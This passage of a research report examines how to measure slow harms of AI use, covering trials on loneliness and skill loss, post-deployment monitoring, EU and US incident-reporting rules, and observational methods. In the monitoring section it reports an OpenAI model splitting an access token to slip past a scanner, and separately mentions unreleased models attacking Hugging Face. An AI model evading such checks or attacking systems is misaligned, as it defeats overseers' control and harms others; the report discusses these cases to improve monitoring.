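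The researchers had also planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3. A trial too small to detect the true effect reliably tends to reach significance only when chance has inflated the estimate. Repeated surveys made this trial more sensitive than the plan suggests, but it needs repeating with more people. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better, a problem shared by the trials of quitting Facebook.

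People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. This pattern would fit harm that built up over years. But early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, and the researchers could not randomise when people joined. Switching AI off can also miss lasting harm, as it can with social media feeds, because two weeks without AI would restore few lost friendships.

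| What people were assigned to | Compared with | Length | Social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with an AI companion | No chats | 7 days | Less lonely just after a chat, on four days |
| A warmer chatbot | A colder one | 4 weeks | No detectable difference in social health |
| An AI that agrees | A neutral one | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with real contact 0.20 SD lower |
| Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks' follow-up | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower, then 0.16 |

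The results differ mostly because the trials were designed differently. A chat can lift someone's mood for an hour without making them less lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues compared two styles of a chatbot that people used for a few minutes a day, whereas the two-week group gave up every AI assistant they used. Only that last trial comes close to testing whether ordinary AI use makes people lonelier, and its result applies to people willing to stop for $40 a week.

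### Skill after the assistant is gone

Trials of skill can give everyone the same test, whether or not they had help earlier. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. They practised mathematics with ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI, and then took a test without AI. KQED reported the gains during practice.

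| Group, compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor version that gives hints | 127% more | Little or no loss |

A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have expected both groups to do better on the test. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton she worried that students who use such tools as a crutch won't build the skills they need to use the tools well. The reversal appeared quickly because students took each test in the same class as the practice, so a tester who took the assistant away for half an hour would have found the problem on the first day.

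*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a smaller loss among 585 people who practised fraction problems. Once the AI was taken away, those who had used it solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who had not, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. Undergraduates in a supervised room studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but not for those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use it, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the more motivated ones may have chosen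 to ask for explanations.

Differences between the tests could explain the conflict. In the Turkish trial, the test measured the same work that ChatGPT had done for students. In the essay trial, the test measured knowledge of the topic, and the AI did some of the writing, which left students more time to read. The Turkish trial also assigned the hints at random, so it is better evidence that the way people use AI matters.

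Testing people too soon, or on the same material, can hide a loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found modest benefits and no harm after the AI was removed, but its follow-up came immediately after the task and asked about the same problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. Among people who used the AI, scores during the assisted phase overestimated later unaided scores. Assisted scores are a poor measure of skill, and the error grows with the amount of help people receive.

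These experiments measured skill within a week at most. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the closest evidence of a slow effect, a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. Talking to an AI made people more accurate right away, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over the weeks.

### What a month-long trial misses

If a company replaces its model halfway through a trial, the comparison between groups is still fair, but researchers can't tell which model caused the result. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using a model whose weights they controlled, though it was much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Randomly staggering when groups start would also help separate the effect of a new model from that of accumulated use, because a new model would affect every group on the same date, while accumulated use would affect each group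 after the same number of months.

Interference is a problem here too, because researchers rarely survey people outside the trial. When a participant stops using ChatGPT and asks a friend for help instead, the researchers count the extra company as a benefit to the participant, but they don't find out whether the friend was pleased or resented the interruption.

Some effects may take years to appear. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) reports how long students spent on problems in ALEKS, a learning program sold by McGraw Hill, where both authors work. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. Researchers running a three-month trial would have seen about a tenth of that decline. The study was not randomised, and the decline may reflect more students taking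 up AI each quarter as much as any gradual change in individual students.

### A trial lasting a year

Suppose researchers want to test whether a year of ordinary AI use makes people lonelier, and to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, as in the two-week trial. They can start with the sample-size formula for holdouts.

| Assumption | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone complies and stays | 1,600 |
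| A quarter of the abstaining group uses AI anyway | 2,800 |
| In addition, 30% of each group drops out | 4,100 |

Measuring loneliness at the start would reduce the number of participants needed. If people's scores at the start and the end correlate at 0.7, the last figure falls by about half, to 2,100 people. Paying 2,100 people $40 a week to abstain for a year would cost about $4.4 million.

Researchers should survey all participants each quarter, include a short test taken without AI, and pay those who drop out for answering two or three questions, so that the losses distort the results less. They should also follow people after the year ends, because in the two-week trial, differences in people's sense of competence and independence appeared only at the follow-up.

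Few people who need AI at work would give it up for a year, so the result of a trial that required this would not apply to them. It may be more practical to let everyone keep an assistant and randomise how it behaves. One group's assistant could give hints before answers and sometimes suggest asking a colleague. The effect would probably be smaller than that of giving up AI. If it were half as large, the trial would need 8,400 people per group, which a large AI company could easily manage.

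*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes measuring a checking tool's effect on skill at work by giving the tool to teams in random order and planting errors for them to find. Randomising whole teams stops people with the tool from sharing its answers with colleagues who don't have it, but it requires more people. If a tenth of the variation in clerks' skill comes from differences between clinics, a trial with ten clerks per clinic needs 1.9 times as many clerks as one that randomises them individually. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with two fixed groups would then take 760 clerks, or 76 clinics, in each group. The paper also proposes separately assigning some teams at random to extra training, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents skill from declining.

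The main ethical objection is to giving people something that researchers expect to harm them. If the one-in-11 figure held, and 2,100 people discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, about 190 more of them would come to miss the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, weekly debriefings and an explanation at the end, but a review board might accept those safeguards for four weeks and not for a year. Researchers could instead compare the product people already use with a version they expect to be safer, so that nobody gets a worse product than they would have had anyway.

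Withholding AI can also hurt people, who may fall behind at work or school. Dora Zhao and colleagues consider complete abstention neither practical nor desirable, because people benefit from these tools. A payment of about $2,000 is hard for a poor person to refuse, even if they would lose more than that by giving up AI. A school that knows about the Turkish results could hardly justify giving its pupils unrestricted ChatGPT for a year, although many of them already have it at home, where nobody is measuring how it affects their test scores.

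## What post-deployment monitoring measures

Pupils who use ChatGPT at home are not part of any trial, but OpenAI has records of their conversations. *Post-deployment monitoring*, the systematic observation of a system and its effects after release, relies on records like these. What it detects depends on how much of the record someone examines at once. The table uses the refund agent to show four levels of examination.

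| Level | Example from the shop | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | One refund | The shop, and often the model's developer |
| Trajectory | Everything the agent did in one run | The shop, and often the developer |
| User over time | One customer's claims over a year | The shop, if it keeps and links the records |
| Society | Refunds at every shop that uses the same model | Nobody in full |

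A chatbot's developer usually runs the product itself, so it takes the shop's place in the table.

### Single actions and false alarms

The simplest monitor is a *classifier*, a program that judges each message or action and flags those that look harmful. It can miss harm that a system spreads over several actions. At OpenAI, a scanner blocked a command from the long-running model because the command contained an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so no command contained the whole token.

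Classifiers also make mistakes about individual conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's classifiers. They had a language model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared the scores with the classifiers' flags across groups of similar conversations. The scores and flags broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and players working out the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These error estimates assume that the language model's scores were right.

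Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million sessions are harmful. A classifier that detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce 9,000 correct flags and 999,900 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 84,000 hours.

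| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,999 | 47% |

A company could run a second classifier on the flagged sessions. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct, and reviewers would have about 18,000 sessions to read. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, because both classifiers may flag a monster's combat statistics as violent.

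### Whole conversations

A monitor can avoid some of these errors by reading a whole trajectory, as OpenAI's does for its long-running model. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million whole consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. They call a person *situationally disempowered* if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

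The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation in which a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot has severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality.

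| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
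| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about software | Under 1% |

The rates are low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The counts for the last two signs of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could detect these signs only if the user revealed them in the same conversation.

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence that the ratings are precise. On a four-level scale, a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first model also discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as high-precision estimates.

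To look for a trend, they applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even in conversations on the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain the whole increase. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models but continued over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started giving ratings.

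Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much lower where users had acted against their values, probably because these users often expressed regret, but it was still above average where users had adopted distorted beliefs. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore learn about harms that users recognise, but could also be rewarded for harms that go unnoticed.

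### One user over many weeks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of users show signs of crisis or unhealthy attachment. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. The last column multiplies OpenAI's shares by that number.

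| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added. OpenAI calls the figures initial and says that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. Suppose 0.15% is the raw share of users a classifier flagged, and the classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The true share would then be about 0.06%. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgments about whether a response was acceptable, so even the expert judgments are uncertain.

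The weekly share of users who are heavily attached to ChatGPT does not show how long they stay attached. A weekly figure of 1.2 million could mean that the same people were attached all year, or that a different 1.2 million were attached each week, for a total of about 62 million. Only the first would suggest lasting dependence.

OpenAI also warns that its tools will change and that future figures may not be comparable with these. If the share rose to 0.20% next year, outsiders could not tell whether attachment had grown or the classifier had improved. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by rating every month's conversations with the same model and instructions. They could do this only because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones.

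OpenAI carries some information from one conversation to the next in safety summaries, which are notes on earlier warning signs. In tests where the risk became clear only across several conversations, OpenAI reports that the updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases of harm to others. It keeps the summaries for a limited time and only for acute dangers, so they are unlikely to reveal a dependence that grows over a year. OpenAI says parents of teenagers can also receive safety notifications through ChatGPT's parental controls, but these too depend on something in a conversation looking alarming.

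### When no session is worth flagging

A slow harm may develop entirely through sessions that would each pass a careful review. Suppose a woman faces ten personal decisions a week, such as how to answer her sister or whether to complain to her landlord. In January she asks a chatbot to make one of them, and by December it makes nine. She opens a new conversation each time, and every answer is polite and sensible.

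The disempowerment study's scale rates a user who "regularly" delegates significant decisions as a moderate case and one who occasionally asks for direction as mild. A rater who sees one conversation cannot know there were eight others that week. The woman would probably look like an occasional user in each of her several hundred conversations.

Comparing one week with the next would not help much to show that a user is handing more of her decisions to a chatbot. If her reliance rises steadily, the number of decisions the chatbot makes for her grows by less than 0.2 each week, while chance moves that number by one or two. Comparing the first three months of a year with the last three would make the change obvious, because the chatbot's share of her decisions would have risen from about 20% to about 80%. To make that comparison, the developer would have to link a year of her private conversations,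 which many users would rather it didn't do.

Even a year of a user's conversations with an AI would not show whether she was worse off. She might be using it to save time for the decisions that matter, as might a town council that lets AI draft its documents.

The clinic clerk's change of habit would not appear in the AI system's records, so the clinic would have to record something else, such as how long each letter stays open before the clerk signs it. If that time fell from two minutes to five seconds, the clinic could see the change long before a patient received a wrong dose.

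### Patterns across many users

Anthropic built Clio, the tool behind the disempowerment study, to find patterns across conversations without staff having to read them. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups the nearby ones.
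3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. On 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to do it every week.

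Clio can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, Anthropic's staff noticed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together, and Anthropic banned them. For such investigations, staff switch off the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts.

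Clio could help with slow failures, since analysts can colour its groups of conversations by how fast they are growing. A steady rise in conversations where people ask a chatbot to settle family arguments would show up even if each one looked harmless. But Clio's summaries describe only what people type, and the tool cannot prove that a pattern is absent. The published results also exclude business customers, so a shop's refund agent would not appear in them.

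Privacy limits how widely a company can share monitoring results. Clio's descriptions are free text, which makes it hard to guarantee mathematically that they reveal nothing about individuals, so Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

The main sources on harms outside any one company's records are collections of incidents. The OECD's monitor gathers AI-related news headlines and has the same bias towards sudden, dramatic failures as the public incident databases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from individuals and analysing them together. One patient with a wrong dose in a letter may assume it was a one-off mistake, but 40 such reports about the same drafting tool would suggest a problem with the tool or the way clinics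 use it.

### What companies have to report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

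Most of this is not yet binding in practice. An amending law, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. According to the European Parliament, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal for that law also dropped a common monitoring plan for all firms, and without one their results would be harder to compare.

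Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties, which Tech Policy Press lists as testing the models, documenting the results, and tracking and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California and New York have also passed reporting laws for these developers.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
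| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The two state laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they would not cover a gradual rise in users' dependence. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are broader but also depend on an incident occurring. According to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or finds one reasonably likely. Providers can report in stages while they investigate.

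The Commission's draft guidance makes this requirement easier to satisfy because an indirect link is enough, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For example, a doctor might act on a wrong medical analysis and harm a patient. If the clinic's drafting system counted as high-risk, a wrong dose that reached a patient could be reportable. But the report would cover only that dose, and no one would have to report the three months in which the clerk stopped reading.

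The rules also leave out misbehaviour that has not yet caused harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model acts in ways nobody intended but without concrete consequences. A report about a slow failure would be most useful at this stage.

Unreleased models are a further gap. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a model goes on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to change this after unreleased OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's long-running model also failed during internal use, so the exemption could cover many of the failures that a cautious developer finds before release.

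*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for stronger information-sharing rules. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible only when OpenAI announced it five days later.

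### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside AI companies mostly see what the companies choose to publish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information used for monitoring into three kinds: where developers' models are in use, what people do with particular applications, and what harm results. Developers have much of the first kind, and the firms that run the applications have much of the second. News reports and complaints supply part of the third, and few people can connect all three.

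Public collections of conversations are a poor substitute for companies' own records. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with two such collections. One contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had more users testing models' limits. Neither would be a good sample for studying how ordinary people rely on chatbots.

Outsiders often cannot tell which model they are studying. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that public documents and standard access were generally not enough to verify that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving. This makes slow failures particularly hard to study. If a chatbot's answers get worse between March and September, a researcher cannot be sure whether longer use has exposed a weakness or the company has replaced the model. *Silent Updates* proposes behavioural tests to determine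 when a company must disclose a change, and legal protection for outsiders who run benchmarks for oversight.

Several critics think the field still puts too much of its effort into testing before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that evaluation has focused mainly on these tests, and that the incentive to deploy quickly makes their limitations worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses how much developers disclose, added seven indicators on monitoring after release. Such an index can show that a company describes its monitoring, but not that the monitoring works.

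*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when the data systems generate in ordinary operation can support claims about their quality. Suppose a shop's log shows that a classifier checked every refund for a year and blocked 40. The log proves that the shop ran the check, but it would look the same whether the classifier had missed two improper refunds or 2,000. To estimate how many it missed, the shop would have to review a random sample of the refunds that passed.

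Companies could give outsiders more information without releasing any conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other developers could measure disempowerment in the same way, though models and users differ too much between companies for the rates to be directly comparable. An outside auditor could supply the instructions, and the developer could run them on a random sample of conversations each month and send back only the counts. The developer would still control the sample, so the auditor would need some way to check that nobody had removed the worst conversations.

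## Whether observation can replace controlled experiments

An auditor with a representative sample of conversations could estimate how often users show a sign of harm but could not tell whether the chatbot caused it. That would require knowing how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. A controlled experiment estimates this from a randomly assigned control group, while an observational study needs another comparison. Researchers have tested such comparisons on questions that experiments had already answered.

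### What an observational study has to assume

Suppose clerks who use an AI drafting tool every day miss 12% of the errors in a set of letters, and clerks who rarely use it miss 8%. The clerks decided for themselves how much to use it. If the daily users were less careful to begin with and would have missed 10% anyway, the tool accounts for only two of the four points. In general,

observed difference = effect of the treatment + difference that would have existed anyway.

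Random assignment makes the last term zero on average. Without it, a researcher has to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics are comparable across groups. Statisticians call this assumption *unconfoundedness*, and no test can confirm it, because it concerns characteristics that nobody recorded.

The researcher also needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of person in the study had a chance of treatment strictly between 0 and 1. If every clerk over 50 uses the tool, the researcher has no untreated clerks of that age to compare them with and cannot estimate the tool's effect on them from the data.

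Finally, the groups must not interfere with each other the way the 100 agencies did by hiring from one pool of officials. Experiments need this assumption too.

### Four ways to find a comparison

A *before-and-after comparison* uses the same people, at an earlier date, as the control. The holiday season would confound it in the shop. If the manager compared only the weeks just before and after the release, she might find no rise in refunds, because a slow failure would barely have started.

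*Difference-in-differences* also subtracts the change in a group that did not get the treatment. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger found that average employment at fast-food restaurants rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, which implies that the higher wage added about 2.75 workers per restaurant. Other economists disputed the result.

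The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is harder to believe over longer periods. If the two trends differ by 0.1 points a month for some unrelated reason, the error is 0.3 points after three months and 3.6 after three years. A slow failure also makes the trends separate gradually, so it can look the same in the data as an unrelated difference.

A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of several untreated groups, chosen to match the treated group's past. California began a large anti-smoking programme after a vote in 1988. Alberto Abadie and two colleagues built a synthetic California from five other states whose weighted average cigarette sales had followed California's before the programme. By 2000, annual sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one. Observation can thus detect an effect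 that builds up over a decade, if similar places go without the treatment for just as long.

In a *natural experiment*, an event outside people's control determines who gets the treatment. One occurred in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing the block rose. The ban allowed a clean comparison, but it was too short and too easily bypassed to reveal much about slow effects.

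### Pandora's adverts

Companies that sell advertising can run experiments on millions of people, so they can check observational methods against a reliable answer. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora gave random groups of listeners different numbers of adverts for 21 months, starting in June 2014. Pandora calculated each listener's group from their user ID, so people stayed in the same group throughout and new listeners joined one automatically. Almost 35 million people took part.

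The researchers then used standard observational methods to estimate the effect of one extra advert per hour from the control group alone. Its 18 million listeners heard different numbers of adverts for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Method | Change in hours listened | Change in days with any listening |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% |
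| Regression that allows for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Changes over time in the same listeners | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The last row covers only listeners who were active before the experiment. For them, the experimental results were −2.3% and −2.1%, so the observational estimate for days was fairly close, but the estimate for hours was almost three times too large.

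Goli and colleagues suspect that part of the error comes from limits on how often one person can hear the same advert. People who listen all day run out of adverts, so they hear fewer per hour. The long listening causes the low number of adverts, but in a regression the low number appears to cause the long listening.

Adding more information about listeners made the estimate for hours worse. The simple regression overstated the effect, and two more elaborate methods both gave even higher estimates, so a researcher without the experiment would have had reason to think the simple regression's estimate was too low. The sample size did not prevent the error. The simple regression's estimate for hours was too high even though its margin of error was less than 0.1 points on either side.

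The observational estimates for paid subscriptions had the wrong sign. In the experiment, each extra advert per hour raised the share of listeners who paid for the advert-free service by about 0.14 percentage points, whereas the observational estimates showed a fall of 0.10 to 0.15 points. A fall was plausible, because more adverts could stop people from forming the habit that leads them to subscribe.

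Even the best observational method depended on the experiment, because the researchers knew to compare listeners 20 months apart only after the experiment had shown how long the effect took. A 1% increase in adverts cut listening by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% in the long run, and the effect had reached only about half its final size after six months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Researchers therefore can't infer the delay for one outcome from the delay for another, even within one product.

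### Facebook's adverts

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) checked observational methods against 15 randomised campaigns on Facebook. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Simulations showed that, for some campaigns, a missing variable would have had to explain more than all the recorded user data combined to correct the error.

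In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They measured *lift*, the percentage by which an advert raises the share of people who do something. One method, matching, compared people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the advert. The other, double machine learning, trained one model to predict who would see the advert and another to predict who would respond, and used both to adjust the comparison.

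| Median lift | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually improved on a plain comparison of people who had and had not seen the advert, but neither was reliable. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses details of each automatic auction for advertising space to show adverts to people it expects to respond, and it does not normally keep those details. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept the details and obtained an estimate that matched a randomised trial. Observation can therefore work when researchers have a record of why each person got the treatment.

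### Better agreement in medicine

The effects of advertising are hard to measure by observation, because they are small and an algorithm shows the ads to the people most likely to buy. Drug researchers have had more success. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, published in 2023, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used American insurance records to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. They copied each trial's rules about who was eligible, which drugs they took and which outcomes counted.

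Across all 32 trials, the results from the records had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the gap. But Rachel Heyard and colleagues later traced much of the disagreement to specific differences in design. One was that some drugs take a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking them before then.

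Studies of AI would have the same problem. People who use a chatbot for a year are those who did not give up on it, so they may be the people it suits best or the ones most attached to it.

Many of the drug studies compared two treatments for the same illness, so everyone in them had sought treatment. A study comparing lonely people who use a chatbot with those who do not is much more like the advertising case. Researchers could get closer to the drug studies by comparing users of two similar chatbots, but this would show only which chatbot was worse, not whether either did harm.

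### A natural experiment at American colleges

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates it reached each college with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges still waiting, and found that Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

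Facebook started with elite colleges, so the comparison works only if mental health at early and late colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. The staggered dates do help to rule out national events as an explanation, because those would have affected all the colleges at once.

The effect is somewhat larger than the gains of 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations found when individuals quit Facebook. One possible reason is that whole colleges joined, so the estimate includes effects on students whose friends had changed their habits, which a trial of individuals would miss. The studies also covered different people and different versions of the site. Facebook had no news feed for most of this period, so the finding is not evidence about ranking algorithms.

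### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple way to judge such findings in 2017. Their *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain an association completely. It starts from the *risk ratio*, RR, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The hidden factor would have to be E times as common in the treated group, and people with it would have to be E times as likely to suffer the outcome.

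| Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 10.7 (smoking and lung cancer, in an early study) | 20.9 |

Suppose heavy chatbot users have 1.2 times the usual risk of depression. Living alone could explain the whole increase if it were 1.7 times as common among heavy users and raised the risk of depression 1.7 times. Both figures are plausible. If heavy users had five times the usual risk, a factor like this would have to be 9.5 times as common among them and raise the risk 9.5 times, and researchers would probably have noticed it.

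Facebook's experiments give a rough idea of how much bias to expect. If the true lift is 5% and the estimate is 24%, bias has multiplied the risk ratio by 1.24 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.2. For the early steps, the figure is about 1.4. Both figures come from medians, and the bias was much larger in some campaigns. Bias of this size could fully explain an observed risk ratio of 1.2, but a ratio of 5 would still be about 3.6 after dividing by 1.4.

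Many of the slow harms that trials have looked for are small. The rise in depressive symptoms described earlier, from 10% to 10.9% of users, corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.09 and an E-value of 1.4. An observational study that found an effect this small could not rule out a modest hidden cause as the explanation.

### Doctors who lost an assistant

One of the best-known studies of lost skill shows the difficulty. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

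The doctors may have come to depend on the AI. But the number of colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. When they used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original rate. That would fit either a general loss of skill or a change in the patients.

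Detection was 1.27 times as likely before the AI arrived, which gives an E-value of 1.9. At the weaker end of the margin of error, the E-value is only about 1.3, so a fairly small change in patients or workload could explain the decline. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it does not show that AI caused the decline. If some clinics had received the AI six months later than others, in random order, the study could have compared doctors who had the AI with doctors who did not yet have it over the same months.

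### Young workers, AI and remote work

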